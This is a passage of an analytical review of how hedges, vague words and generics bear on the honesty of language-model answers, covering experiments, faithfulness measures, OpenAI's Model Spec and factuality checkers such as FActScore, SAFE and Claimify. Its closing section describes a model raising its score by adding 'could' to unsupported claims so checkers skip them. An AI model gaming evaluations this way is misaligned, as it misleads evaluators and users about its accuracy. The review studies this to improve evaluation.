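Suppose Bea says it was three o'clock, a bystander objects "that's not true, it was 3:03", and she replies "fine, it was 3:03". Lasersohn and Carter can easily explain why she concedes, since on their accounts what she said was literally false. Wilson and Sperber can also grant that it was false, but they need to explain why she should concede anything if truth was never the standard. Armstrong thinks she spoke truly, so her concession seems hardest for him to explain, but his account can do so because it lets the acceptable meanings of a word change during a conversation. Once somebody insists on minutes, "three o'clock" no longer covers 3:03, and Bea's "fine" accepts the new standard without admitting that she broke the old one. Her grudging tone fits this explanation, since she would have said "sorry" if her watch had stopped and it was really 4:15.

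The word "exactly" is a better test. If Lena arrived at 9:02, it is natural to say "Lena arrived at nine, but not at nine exactly". Carter points out that the reverse order, "Lena didn't arrive at nine exactly, but she arrived at nine", sounds wrong. Both sentences join the same two claims, so a difference in truth can't explain why only one sounds wrong. In Lasersohn's theory, "exactly" affects only the phrase it is attached to, so the order shouldn't matter. Carter thinks "not exactly" makes the two minutes matter from then on, so the speaker can no longer say loosely that Lena arrived at nine. Armstrong mentions a different problem for Wilson and Sperber. "Exactly" changes what a sentence means, but in their theory considerations of relevance apply only after the listener has worked out what the words mean.

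Denials are even harder for Lasersohn's account to handle. "Lena didn't arrive at nine" is literally true if she arrived at 9:02, but it would mislead anyone who wasn't counting minutes, because it suggests that she came at some quite different time. If she arrived at exactly nine, the halo of "Lena didn't arrive at nine" includes the true proposition that she didn't arrive at 9:02, so by Lasersohn's rule a speaker could properly deny that she arrived at nine, which can't be right. Armstrong's rule seems to have the same problem. If the bell rang during the first of his three intervals, "the bell didn't ring at 6:00" is true on the other two readings, so the rule counts both that sentence and its opposite as true. On Carter's account, the denial rules out every arrival that the loose assertion would have allowed, which is what people actually take it to mean.

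Carter's account therefore fits the evidence best. It suggests that an honest speaker should make sure that what the listener will take from a sentence is true, given the differences that matter to him, rather than say only what is literally true. If Lena arrived at 9:02, a rule of literal truth would forbid "Lena arrived at nine", which tells most listeners what they want to know, and permit "Lena didn't arrive at nine", which misinforms them.

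A speaker can misjudge which differences matter to the listener. Bea doesn't know whether Alf has a train to catch. When in doubt, she can give the exact time, since "3:03" is no longer than "three o'clock". A model can also take a cue from the user, because small differences matter once someone has asked for the exact time or has been giving times to the minute.

### When imprecision pays

Bea gains nothing by rounding, but Sun and Papadokonstantaki (2023), in *Lying Aversion and Vague Communication*, studied what people do when being imprecise earns them money. In their online study, 231 students at Washington University in St. Louis each saw a random whole number from 1 to 10, reported it, and received half the number they reported in dollars. A student who saw a 6 could tell the truth for $3 or claim a 10 for $5.

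The students did this twice, with a new number each time. In one round they had to report a single number. In the other they could report as many numbers as they liked, and a computer picked one of them at random to set the payment. Sun and Papadokonstantaki counted a report as a lie only if it left out the true number. (They call the lists "vague", although a list has sharp edges in a way that "often" doesn't.) A student who saw 6 could thus report "6, 9 or 10" without lying, and expect a payment based on

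$$\frac{6+9+10}{3} \approx 8.33$$

or about $4.17. No other list containing 6 pays more on average.

The sessions differed in whether the experimenters could link reports to names and whether they could see the true numbers. If everyone had reported the number they saw, the average would have been about 5.5.

| Session | Students | Average report, single number | Average report, lists allowed | Share who used a list |
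|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named, true number hidden | 79 | 7.00 | 8.28 | 75% |
| Anonymous, true number hidden | 55 | 8.16 | 8.49 | 51% |
| Anonymous, true number visible | 97 | 7.62 | 8.13 | 48% |

When these students had to report a single number, 43% lied. When they could report lists, only 31% lied, yet the average report went up. Sixteen students lied in the single-number round but told the truth in the list round, and fifteen of them had claimed a 10 when they lied. The average report of these sixteen fell from 9.9 to 8.7, so they were apparently willing to accept a little less money to avoid an outright lie, but not to give up the whole advantage of lying.

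Another 51 students told the truth in both rounds, but when they could use lists, they reported, on average, almost two points more than the numbers they had seen. But of the 67 students whose reports were truthful in the round with lists, 16 gave just the number they had seen, even though it was below 10 and a list would have earned them more.

Attaching students' names to their reports made them report lower numbers when they had to give just one, with an average of 7.0 compared with 8.2 in the comparable anonymous sessions. When students gave lists, the gap almost disappeared. But about half of the named students' lists were unbroken runs, such as "6 to 10", compared with about a third in the anonymous sessions. Reporting "6 to 10" pays someone who saw a 6 slightly less than reporting "6, 9 or 10", but it looks much more like honest uncertainty. Sun and Papadokonstantaki suspect that students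 feared the more profitable lists would look like lies.

The experiment is a limited guide to ordinary evasion. The students saw new numbers in each round, so luck may account for some of the change between rounds. More importantly, nobody needed the information, so the results can't show how much harm a truthful but imprecise answer does to a patient or a voter who relies on it. They do show why a speaker might prefer such an answer to a lie. They also show that someone checking only for false statements would accept "6, 9 or 10" and conclude that honesty had improved, even as the average report moved further from the truth.

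### Telling an informative hedge from a self-protective one

A hedge can protect the speaker without being evasive. Someone who honestly says "I think" deserves less blame if she is wrong. Van Elswyk calls hedging strategic when it serves the speaker but the listener would be better off with a different hedge or none. The listener then ends up with a weaker belief than the speaker could have justified. Strategic hedging is very hard to catch because the speaker can always say that she had doubts.

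A hedged claim still commits the speaker to something, and Benton and van Elswyk tie her responsibility to the position she represents herself as having. Asking about her doubts is one way to find out what she is committed to. If a pharmacist says that two drugs are "probably safe together", it is fair to ask "why only probably?" She might answer that nobody has tested the combination in people over 80, which gives an 85-year-old patient a reason for caution but largely reassures a 30-year-old. If she can only say that one never knows, her hedge had little to do with these two drugs.

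Her other answers are evidence too. A hedge is informative only if she uses it more when she is unsure than when she is sure. By Bayes' rule, hearing one changes the odds that she is unsure as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{unsure}\mid\text{hedge})}{P(\text{sure}\mid\text{hedge})} = \frac{P(\text{unsure})}{P(\text{sure})}\times\frac{P(\text{hedge}\mid\text{unsure})}{P(\text{hedge}\mid\text{sure})}$$

If she hedges 80% of the claims she is unsure of and 20% of those she is sure of, a hedge makes the odds that she is unsure four times as high. If she hedges 80% of both, the last fraction is 1 and the listener learns nothing from a hedge. Van Elswyk notes that somebody who knows a speaker well can correct for her habits, for example by treating her "probably" as a sign that she knows. But that works only if she still hedges some claims more heavily than others, and a stranger can't do it. This test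 requires many answers, so it works better on a language model, which can answer thousands of questions, than on a pharmacist.

Another way to test a hedge is to ask whether the speaker would still use it if nobody could blame her for being wrong. Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that it is "hard to say" which of two operations is better, then tells a colleague over lunch that she would have the second one without hesitation. Her hedge to the patient didn't reflect doubt about which operation was better. A listener can sometimes get the unhedged answer by asking "what would you do in my place?"

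Some phrases are easier to judge because they concern only blame. "This isn't medical advice", like "don't hold me to this", doesn't indicate which part of an answer is doubtful or how doubtful it is, so it doesn't help a patient decide whether to take the tablets. A parent who reads "I'm not sure about the dose for children", however, knows what to check.

The wrong kind of hedge can also be evasive. Suppose a pharmacist knows that a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, but tells her patient "it may possibly affect the liver". She is sure that it does so in a few patients, but she hasn't told him how often. By expressing doubt she doesn't have, she avoids both frightening him and committing herself to a figure.

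Speakers who hedge too much are not always to blame. Some hedge to avoid conflict with a listener who bristles at certain political opinions. Others hedge because listeners punish people like them for sounding confident, which van Elswyk regards as an injustice to the speaker. The listener still loses information in both cases. But hedging accurately need not make a speaker less credible. Van Elswyk cites experiments by Tenney and others in which people who had given wrong information seemed more believable if they had sounded hesitant about it than if they had sounded sure.

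## By what standard is a model's general claim honest?

Suppose researchers randomly assign 80 patients to take either a new drug or a placebo, a dummy pill with no active ingredient. Of the 40 who take the drug, 12 feel drowsy. Of the 40 who take the placebo, 4 do. A bus driver who has just been prescribed the drug asks a language model about drowsiness, and this trial is the only evidence the model has. It could give any of these answers:

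- "It causes drowsiness."
- "It often causes drowsiness."
- "It may cause drowsiness."
- "About 3 in 10 felt drowsy in one small trial."

One could call an answer honest because it is true, because it leaves the driver with an accurate belief, or because its wording matches what the model believes. Which answer counts as honest depends on the standard.

To apply any of them, we need to know what the trial supports. If the model starts by treating every possible rate of drowsiness as equally likely, its belief about the rate among people on the drug will have this mean and standard deviation after the trial:

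$$\text{mean} = \frac{12+1}{40+2} \approx 0.31 \qquad \text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{0.31 \times 0.69}{43}} \approx 0.07$$

The same calculation for the placebo group gives a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The best estimate is therefore that the drug raises the rate of drowsiness by 19 percentage points, and the probability that it raises the rate is about 99%. The probability that more than half of the people who take it feel drowsy is below 1%. So the model can be almost certain that the drug makes some people drowsy, but it can only roughly estimate how many.

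### Is the sentence true?

Evans and colleagues want AI systems to be "broadly truthful", which includes not using true statements to mislead, but they think this goal is too vague to enforce. A rule against harmful falsehoods would also be hard to enforce, because investigators would have to trace the effects of each statement. They therefore propose a rule against negligent falsehoods, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognized this.

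The great advantage of this rule is that an inspector with the trial results can apply it without investigating what the model or the driver believed. To decide whether a falsehood was negligent, the inspector can compare the answer with similar systems' answers in the same situation. In one of Evans and colleagues' examples, a system that sells hats claims they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type. If almost every other system would have described the hats more accurately, the claim was negligent. A model that read the drug trial and said "most patients feel drowsy" would be negligent for the same reason.

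Ambiguous sentences need an extra step. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest, but false if it means largest in volume. Evans and colleagues suggest giving each interpretation an accuracy score from 0 to 1, weighting it by how likely listeners are to interpret the sentence that way, and adding up the results. Suppose 60% of listeners would take "it causes drowsiness" to mean that the drug makes some people drowsy, and 40% would take it to mean that it makes most people drowsy. The score is then

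$$0.6 \times 0.99 + 0.4 \times 0 \approx 0.59$$

If 90% of listeners chose the first interpretation, the score would be 0.89, even though the evidence about the drug would be the same. So an inspector who uses this method on generics still has to study listeners, which removes part of the rule's advantage.

The other answers are easier to judge. "It often causes drowsiness" is probably false, because people usually take "often" to mean about 70% of the time. Someone used to discussing side effects might accept a lower rate, though. "It may cause drowsiness" is true whether "may" expresses doubt or means that some patients are affected. "About 3 in 10 felt drowsy in one small trial" is also true.

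Hedged claims easily meet a truth standard. Evans and colleagues would even let an AI system say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it added that nearly all scientists disagree. They recognize that models may add caveats to everything, but expect that users will find this irritating and developers will respond. That has happened to some extent. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant, one of the models in ChatGPT, as reducing unnecessary caveats. But users may also dislike caveats they need, so their irritation is a poor guide to which ones to remove.

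Small exaggerations may also escape. Evans and colleagues want to penalize severe falsehoods much more than minor ones, and one option they mention is to score each claim's falsity as

$$(1-\text{accuracy})^a$$

where a larger *a* gives more weight to severe cases. With *a* = 3, ten claims with an accuracy of 0.9 add up to 0.01, while a single outright falsehood counts as 1. This makes sense if the main danger is lying. It would do little to discourage a model from slightly overstating how widely almost every finding applies.

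### Does the listener end up with an accurate belief?

The driver will decide whether to work based on what she believes, and she gains nothing from a true sentence that she misunderstands. This is the best argument for judging an answer by what the user comes to believe from it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, goes some way toward this standard. By default, a model should not mislead people, and OpenAI counts deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as "lying by omission".

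"It causes drowsiness" may lead the driver to think that nearly everyone on the drug gets drowsy, since people tend to interpret generics about unfamiliar animals that way. She may also estimate lower, because she knows that side effects vary from person to person. If she had already felt drowsy and wanted to know whether the drug could be the cause, the generic would be a good answer. "It often causes drowsiness" is worse, since she will probably overestimate the rate by about 40 percentage points.

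"It may cause drowsiness" could convey the rate surprisingly well. When asked for a number, people put "might happen" at 40% on average, only nine points above the model's estimate. But their answers vary widely, and a model that chose "may" without considering the rate would be right by luck. The driver might also conclude that nobody knows whether the drug causes drowsiness, when the evidence that it does is fairly strong.

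The fourth answer gives her the right rate but could mislead her about the cause. On the drug, 3 in 10 felt drowsy, but so did 1 in 10 on the placebo, so the drug seems to account for only about two thirds of the cases. If she hears only the first figure, she will naturally suppose that the drug caused them all. That matters if she is thinking of giving up the drug to avoid drowsiness, but not if she only wants to know how likely she is to feel drowsy at work.

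However, an accurate belief can't be enough for honesty. Suppose a model has learned that this driver doubles every risk it mentions. If 30% of patients felt drowsy, it could tell her 15%, expecting her to believe 30%. Her belief would be accurate, but the model would have lied to her, and if she told her doctor 15%, the doctor would have the wrong figure.

Evans and colleagues suggest a method called truthfulness amplification, which listeners can use to check how they have understood a claim. A user can ask a truthful system whether a day of her own research would change her mind much. A driver who had taken the generic to mean "nearly everyone" should be told yes, if the model can infer how she understood it. This is useful for a suspicious user, but someone who has misunderstood a familiar word like "causes" has no particular reason to ask.

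### Does the wording match the model's own state?

The third standard is closest to what people ordinarily mean by honesty. A speaker can't guarantee that the world is as she thinks, or that her listener will understand her, but she can avoid sounding more or less sure than she is. Doing so also tells her listener how far she trusts her own answer, which he can't look up elsewhere.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned this standard into a measure. It has four steps:

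1. Split the model's response into separate claims. For example, a model might call Barack Obama an American politician and then add "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure", which makes two claims.
2. Score the decisiveness of each claim from 0 to 1. This is the probability that a reader would give to the claim, judging only by the response.
3. Ask the model the same question again, 20 times in the experiments. The intrinsic confidence in a claim is the share of new answers that don't contradict it.
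4. Take the gap between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence for each claim, average the gaps, and subtract the result from 1.

If a response *R* makes *n* claims, written A₁ to Aₙ, its score is

$$\text{faithfulness}(R) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\text{dec}(A_i) - \text{conf}(A_i)\right|$$

Suppose a reader gives the first claim about Obama a probability of 1 and the second 0.6. The model's further answers agree with the first claim every time and with the second 19 times out of 20. The gaps are 0 and 0.35, so the average gap is 0.175 and the score is 0.825. The model lost points because it hedged a date that its further answers almost always agreed with. Overstating its confidence by 0.35 would have lowered the score by the same amount.

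Yona and colleagues used a language model, Gemini Ultra, to extract the claims, score decisiveness and look for contradictions. On 100 examples, its confidence scores had a correlation of 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own judgments. They tested five models from Google and OpenAI on factual questions, nearly all of which needed a short, single-claim answer. Without special instructions, none of the models hedged, even when their answers to the same question conflicted.

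To compare models, Yona and colleagues averaged the scores so that each level of confidence counted equally. Otherwise, a model that always sounded certain would score high just because it was confident most of the time. With this averaging, such a model scores 0.5, and the five models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to hedge when unsure raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one set of questions, but decisiveness still correlated only weakly with confidence.

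The 0.5 baseline makes 0.70 look better than it is. A model could ignore its confidence completely and make every answer sound fifty-fifty. With confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average gap would be

$$\int_0^1 |0.5 - v|\,dv = 0.25$$

This model would score 0.75, higher than any model that Yona and colleagues tested, although its hedges would carry no information. Measuring the correlation between decisiveness and confidence reveals this problem. *MetaFaith* (2025), a later study that uses the same measure, also reports that correlation.

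As an alternative to hedging, Yona and colleagues also told models to give a less specific answer when unsure of the details, such as a decade instead of a year. This barely changed the scores, but the adjusted average could not have shown much improvement. If a model that alternates between 1961 and 1962 answers "the 1960s" instead, its repeated answers will agree, so it can sound certain and be faithful. The adjustment cancels the benefit of moving an answer from low to high confidence. Giving less specific answers may therefore improve faithfulness more than these results suggest.

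### Is a hedged error a hallucination?

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, would reserve the word "hallucination" for a language model's confident errors, although people often use it for any factual error a model makes. They regard a wrong answer with an appropriate hedge as "a hypothesis offered for consideration".

Their argument depends on the difference between calibration and discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives every answer the same confidence can be well calibrated but has no discrimination. Researchers often measure discrimination by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance performance is 0.5, and published results for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85.

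A discrimination score of 0.71 is too low for a model to avoid errors by staying silent. Yona, Geva and Matias simulated a well-calibrated model with that score that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To reduce its error rate to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With a score of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28% of them, and only with a score of 0.95 or higher would it withhold less than 5%.

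Hedging lets a model share uncertain answers without asserting them flatly. Suppose a calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, so about 60 are correct. Withholding them all would deprive users of those 60, and asserting them all flatly would give users about 40 errors stated with confidence. If the model hedges them, users get the correct answers and some warning about the errors. But if it hedged every answer it ever gave, users couldn't tell which were less certain, so its hedges must follow its confidence in each answer.

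Yona, Geva and Matias consider this goal more achievable than eliminating errors, because a model only has to detect and express its confidence, say 0.6, without determining whether the answer is true. They accept that some confident errors will remain. They call these "honest mistakes" and think only better knowledge can fix them.

One of the three objections they answer is that work on uncertainty will distract developers from making models more knowledgeable. They seem right to reply that developers already have strong incentives to improve models' knowledge, and that a knowledgeable model still needs to communicate what it doesn't know.

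Another objection is that users prefer confident answers. Defenders of hedging reply that they don't ask for it in creative work, but the objection still applies when a driver wants a firm answer about a drug. Their better reply is that a model can flag one doubtful date or line of code without hedging everything around it.

The last objection is that models may already contain a signal that separates truth from error, which better methods could extract. Yona, Geva and Matias support the search but doubt that such a signal covers every obscure fact. They also say that usable confidence signals already exist, and cite evidence that models trained to reason at length express their confidence better even though they make more factual errors. This is a good reason to work on hedging now, but it doesn't show that models will stay poor at separating truth from error, a claim they present as a conjecture.

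Changing the meaning of "hallucination" doesn't make any answer more accurate. How much a hedge helps depends on what the listener does with it. If someone asks which television station first showed an obscure series, "I think it was this one" is a useful lead. But if a model wrongly tells a bus driver "I think it's safe to drive", she may take the bus out despite the hedge.

### What consistency leaves out

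Yona, Geva and Matias limit their case to factual questions with clear answers, and set aside long answers, ambiguity and contested claims. Generics fall largely outside it. Suppose a model answers "ducks lay eggs" and says the same in 20 further attempts. Its intrinsic confidence is 1 and the sentence sounds certain, so its faithfulness is perfect. The score doesn't depend on whether the model knows that male ducks don't lay eggs, or on what proportion of ducks the reader will think lay eggs. A model that repeated a false stereotype just as consistently would also get a perfect score.

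In step 3, someone must decide which general claims contradict each other. Suppose the model tells the driver that the drug "often" causes drowsiness, then answers 20 more times, saying "often" in 12 answers and "sometimes" in 8. The model's confidence is 0.6 if "sometimes" contradicts "often" and 1 if the two are compatible. They could be treated as contradictory because people's usual readings of the two words are 37 points apart, or as compatible because something that happens often also happens sometimes.

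In step 2, someone must decide whether a word is a hedge or part of the claim. If "may" in "it may cause drowsiness" is a hedge, and readers take it to mean about 40%, the wording is 0.59 below the 99% confidence that the trial supports, so the score is 0.41. If "may" is part of the claim, and the sentence means that the drug makes some patients drowsy, the sentence is decisive and its score is close to 1. "It causes drowsiness" scores well in either case, although it omits the rate. The report about 3 in 10 patients also scores well, since the model is sure of the trial's results.

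The clearest example of what the measure misses is "It often causes drowsiness." A model that gives this answer every time will get a perfect score, even if it estimates the rate at 31% when asked for a number. By any reasonable standard of honesty, the sentence doesn't match what the model believes. To detect this, an evaluator would have to ask the model for the proportion as well as repeat the original question.

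Yona, Geva and Matias agree that a single confidence score isn't enough for good hedging, because a model's uncertainty can have different sources and its wording should reflect them. The driver faces at least two. Patients react differently to the drug, and a trial of 80 people gives only a rough idea of how many react badly. More trials would reduce the second source of uncertainty but not the first. Yona and colleagues also warn that a model might learn when hedges usually appear without basing them on its own confidence. It could, for example, learn to write "may" before every side effect of a drug.

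### Choosing the closest word

A model with an estimate of the rate can compare it with the usual reading of each frequency word. Write *p* for the true rate and *r* for a word's usual reading. Given the model's belief, the average squared gap between them is

$$\mathbb{E}[(r-p)^2] = (r-0.31)^2 + 0.07^2$$

The first term is the error from choosing an unsuitable word. The second term comes from the small size of the trial and is the same for every word, so the best choice is the word closest to 31%. Taking the square root gives a typical gap in percentage points.

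| Word | Usual reading | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely | 10% | 22 points |
| Sometimes | 33% | 7 points |
| Often | 70% | 40 points |
| Usually | 75% | 45 points |

The model should therefore say "people who take it sometimes feel drowsy". The readings of "sometimes" and "often" come from German students judging work tasks, so a developer would want figures for patients reading about side effects. But "often" would be more accurate than "sometimes" only if patients took "often" to mean between 29% and 33%, which seems unlikely.

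Those students also differed in how they read "sometimes", with a standard deviation of 11 points. Adding the square of that to the formula raises the typical gap to 13 points. The gap stays at 7 for a reader who takes "about 3 in 10" to mean 30%, so using the number instead of the word almost halves the typical error in what a reader believes.

It also matters which rate the sentence describes. "People who take it sometimes feel drowsy" describes everyone who feels drowsy on the drug, which is 31%. "It sometimes causes drowsiness" describes only those whom the drug itself makes drowsy, an estimated 19%, which is closer to what people usually mean by "rarely" than by "sometimes". But "it rarely causes drowsiness" would sound too reassuring to a bus driver whose risk has more than doubled. The model would do better to say that people who take it sometimes feel drowsy, or to give the numbers.

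### What OpenAI asks of its models

In the "Express uncertainty" section of the October 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI tells its models to communicate uncertainty "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior". The need is greater when the model is less sure or when a mistake would do more harm. OpenAI's summaries of its December 2025 and August 2026 updates mention no change to this guidance.

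This standard is mainly about listeners, since it depends on what the user will do. The words "or should" matter because they cover a driver who would ignore a warning that ought to keep her off the road. Under this rule, a model could leave out a trivial doubt that the faithfulness measure would require it to express.

OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. So although Yona, Geva and Matias see a hedged error as a useful hypothesis, OpenAI considers it worse than silence. The two views can still recommend the same behavior, because a model doesn't know in advance whether it is right. Let *g* be how much better a hedged right answer is than no answer, and *l* how much worse a hedged wrong one is. A model that is right with probability *q* should answer if

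$$q\,g > (1-q)\,l \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

If a hedged error does as much harm as a hedged right answer does good, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. If the error does three times as much harm, the threshold rises to 75%. OpenAI's ranking puts the outcomes in order but doesn't give the size of the good or the harm, so it can't settle the threshold.

By default, a model should express doubt in ordinary phrases such as "I think" and avoid stating its uncertainty as a percentage unless asked. It can still tell the driver that about 3 in 10 patients felt drowsy, since that is a proportion of patients and not the model's degree of confidence. OpenAI wants a model to give round numbers or ranges for figures it is unsure of. If asked how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, it may say "over 100" or "100–150", but not "127".

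OpenAI lists several causes of uncertainty, including outdated information, an unclear request and unpredictable future events. The last would cover whether this particular driver will feel drowsy. But none quite covers the choice between "causes" and "sometimes causes" when the model has a good estimate of the rate. For that choice, a developer would have to rely on the more general instruction not to mislead.

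The default against misleading people is also harder to override than the guideline on uncertainty. Only an explicit instruction can override the default, whereas context alone can override the guideline, for example when a user's request implies that she wants something else. A request for a short answer might therefore justify dropping "I think", but not leaving out a fact that the driver needs. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target and doesn't claim that the company's models already meet it fully.

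### Where the standards conflict

The fourth answer does well by all three standards if it includes the placebo result: "About 3 in 10 felt drowsy in one small trial, compared with 1 in 10 on a placebo."

| Answer | Is it true? | Will the driver's belief be accurate? | Does it match the model's belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It causes drowsiness | Yes, if some patients are enough | Rate probably too high | Yes, but omits the rate |
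| It often causes drowsiness | Probably not | Rate much too high | No |
| It may cause drowsiness | Yes | Rate unclear, cause in doubt | Too weak if "may" is a hedge |
| About 3 in 10 felt drowsy in one small trial | Yes | Rate right, drug's effect too large | Yes, but omits the cause |
| The same, with the placebo result | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Better wording won't always resolve the conflict. A model that learned from an outdated leaflet may tell a driver that a drug has no effect on alertness. The sentence matches what the model believes, but it is false and the driver is in danger.

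Even a faithful expression of confidence can mislead. Yona, Geva and Matias use "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, but most listeners will take it to mean that the answer is probably right. A model whose most consistent answers are right only 70% of the time can therefore be faithful and still leave people far too sure of those answers. The two meanings agree only when intrinsic confidence matches accuracy, which *MetaFaith* measures separately. Yona, Geva and Matias accept that users, too, will have to learn what a model's hedges mean.

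The most sensible way to combine the standards is to use each for a different purpose. The model should say only what it believes, which rules out telling the driver "15%" to correct for her habit of doubling. Among the sentences that remain, it should choose the one most likely to leave her with an accurate belief. Outside checks of truth are still necessary, because a model that is sincerely wrong will pass the first test and then state its mistake very clearly.

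To do this, a developer would need the model's estimate of the proportion as well as a measure of the model's consistency. The developer would also need evidence of how people understand each possible sentence in that setting, and such evidence is scarce for generics about drugs.

The model would also have to know something about the decision. Suppose the driver will stay off the road if her risk of drowsiness is above 20%. "Sometimes" and "often" would both lead her to the right choice, while "rarely" would not. But if she is deciding whether to stop treatment, and would stop only at a risk above 50%, "often" could lead her to give up a drug she would have kept taking had she known the rate. A model that doesn't know which decision she faces can ask, or give her both numbers from the trial.

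## How do evaluations score hedged and general claims?

Checking a long answer by hand is slow and expensive. In *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), paying people to check short biographies written by language models cost about $4 per biography. Researchers therefore built programs that use one language model to check another's answers. These programs work much better on names and dates than on hedged general sentences, such as this invented one: "In mice, the drug usually shrinks tumors, and it may help people with lung cancer."

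Suppose the only study of a drug found that it shrank tumors in 40 of 50 mice, and nobody has tried it on people. The sentence "The drug usually shrinks tumors in mice and may do so in people" is then a good summary, since people typically take "usually" to mean about 75%. A program checks the sentence by splitting it into claims, searching for evidence about each one and reaching a verdict. It can drop "usually", "in mice" or "may" before it reaches the verdict.

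### Splitting an answer into facts

Min and colleagues break an answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. A model retrieves passages from a trusted source, which was Wikipedia in their tests, and decides whether the passages support each fact. If an answer *y* contains the set of facts *A*, its score is the share that the source *C* supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

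By this measure, the ChatGPT of early 2023 scored 58% on biographies.

The score rests on three assumptions: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because they contain specific information, and they warn that the method doesn't apply to nuanced or debatable facts. The sentence about mice doesn't fit the first two assumptions. People could reasonably dispute whether a study of 50 mice supports "the drug shrinks tumors", and a patient cares much more about whether the drug helps people than about which animals the researchers used.

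The score also ignores omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but omits how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. "This drug causes drowsiness" has the same fault if the text omits how often this happens.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, keeps all three assumptions. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a 2024 program, extended the approach to other subjects. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE also splits an answer into individual facts, but it looks for evidence with Google Search instead of in a fixed source. Before searching, it rewrites unclear references such as "it" and discards claims that seem irrelevant.

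*VERISCORE* (2024) criticizes both programs for trying to extract every claim, including uncheckable ones, and SAFE's relevance check for discarding some checkable ones. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) repeats these criticisms. Newer programs try to select the checkable claims at the start, so it matters how they treat hedges.

### Which claims get checked

*VERISCORE* introduced a program of the same name that checks only claims describing a single event or state. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), each claim should keep the modifiers needed to identify what it is about, such as time and place, and the program should skip opinions, advice and hypotheticals. "In mice" seems to be a necessary modifier, and "it may help people" could well count as a hypothetical. How the program should treat "usually" is less clear, because a sentence about what usually happens doesn't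 describe a single event.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, introduced Claimify, a program that extracts claims in three stages. It first selects the sentences with checkable content and cuts out the rest. It then looks for ambiguity and drops a sentence if readers who saw the context would probably disagree about what it means. Finally, it splits what remains into separate claims.

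Claimify usually treats speculation as uncheckable. It dropped "this could revolutionize transplantation, wound healing, organ function and lifespan" because of the word "could". It also cut "may not survive much longer" from a sentence about threatened organisms, but kept the threats. It would therefore probably cut "it may help people with lung cancer", and that half of the example would get no verdict.

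The program discards these claims because a search engine can't establish that something *could* happen the way it can establish a date. But some speculation is better founded than others, and a program that discards all of it doesn't measure the difference. The mouse study, for example, gives researchers a reason to think that the drug may help people with lung cancer, but no reason to think that it may cure baldness.

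An evaluation can keep a speculative claim if the claim is attributed to somebody. Metropolitansky and Larson instruct the model to keep a sentence saying that some economists expect a regulation to double production costs, because a checker can find out whether they do. "Some researchers think the drug may help people" would presumably be kept for the same reason, and finding two researchers who think so would be enough to support it.

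Metropolitansky and Larson also list "broad or generic statements" as uncheckable, but they use "generic" in its everyday sense, for platitudes such as one about companies that prioritize ethical considerations. Generics in the linguist's sense can still be extracted as checkable claims, and one of those extracted in their paper is "Traditional African drums are played with bare hands." The model would extract "statins reduce heart attacks" only if it classified the statement as specific enough.

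In the stage that looks for ambiguity, Metropolitansky and Larson tell the model to look for unclear references, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows two readings, but not for vagueness or generality. "The drug causes drowsiness" could mean that it makes some patients drowsy or that it makes most of them drowsy. This stage doesn't check which is meant, so the model that gives the verdict has to choose a reading without stating it.

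Metropolitansky and Larson compared the programs on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. Human annotators judged that 37% of the sentences in the final sample contained no factual claim. The table shows how often each program extracted a claim from those sentences anyway, and how many of all its claims followed from the original text.

| Program | Sentences with a factual claim: extracted something | Sentences without one: extracted something | Extracted claims that follow from the text |
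|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 99.5% | 93.5% | 96.6% |
| VeriScore | 67.8% | 2.1% | 99.2% |
| Claimify | 93.9% | 11.7% | 99.0% |

The comparison probably favors Claimify, because the annotators' guidelines and Claimify's own instructions share many examples of what to exclude. But the difference between SAFE and the newer programs is too large for this overlap to explain. SAFE tries to check nearly everything, while the newer programs leave much of an answer unchecked.

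If an evaluation doesn't check speculative claims, a model can easily improve its score by hedging. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and the evidence supports seven, for a score of 70%. If the model adds "could" to the three unsupported claims, the checker drops them and the score rises to 100%. That seems fair if the model was unsure of exactly those three. But a model that adds "could" to nine claims and leaves one safe claim unhedged also scores 100%.

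SAFE's creators combined it with a score called F1@K, which partly prevents this. Besides the share of claims that are supported, it takes into account how many supported claims the answer contains, compared with a number *K* that readers would want. If *K* is 10 and the checker drops speculation, the model that hedged three claims has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.7, and the one that hedged nine has a recall of only 0.1:

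$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.7}{1 + 0.7} \approx 0.82 \qquad \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.1}{1 + 0.1} \approx 0.18$$

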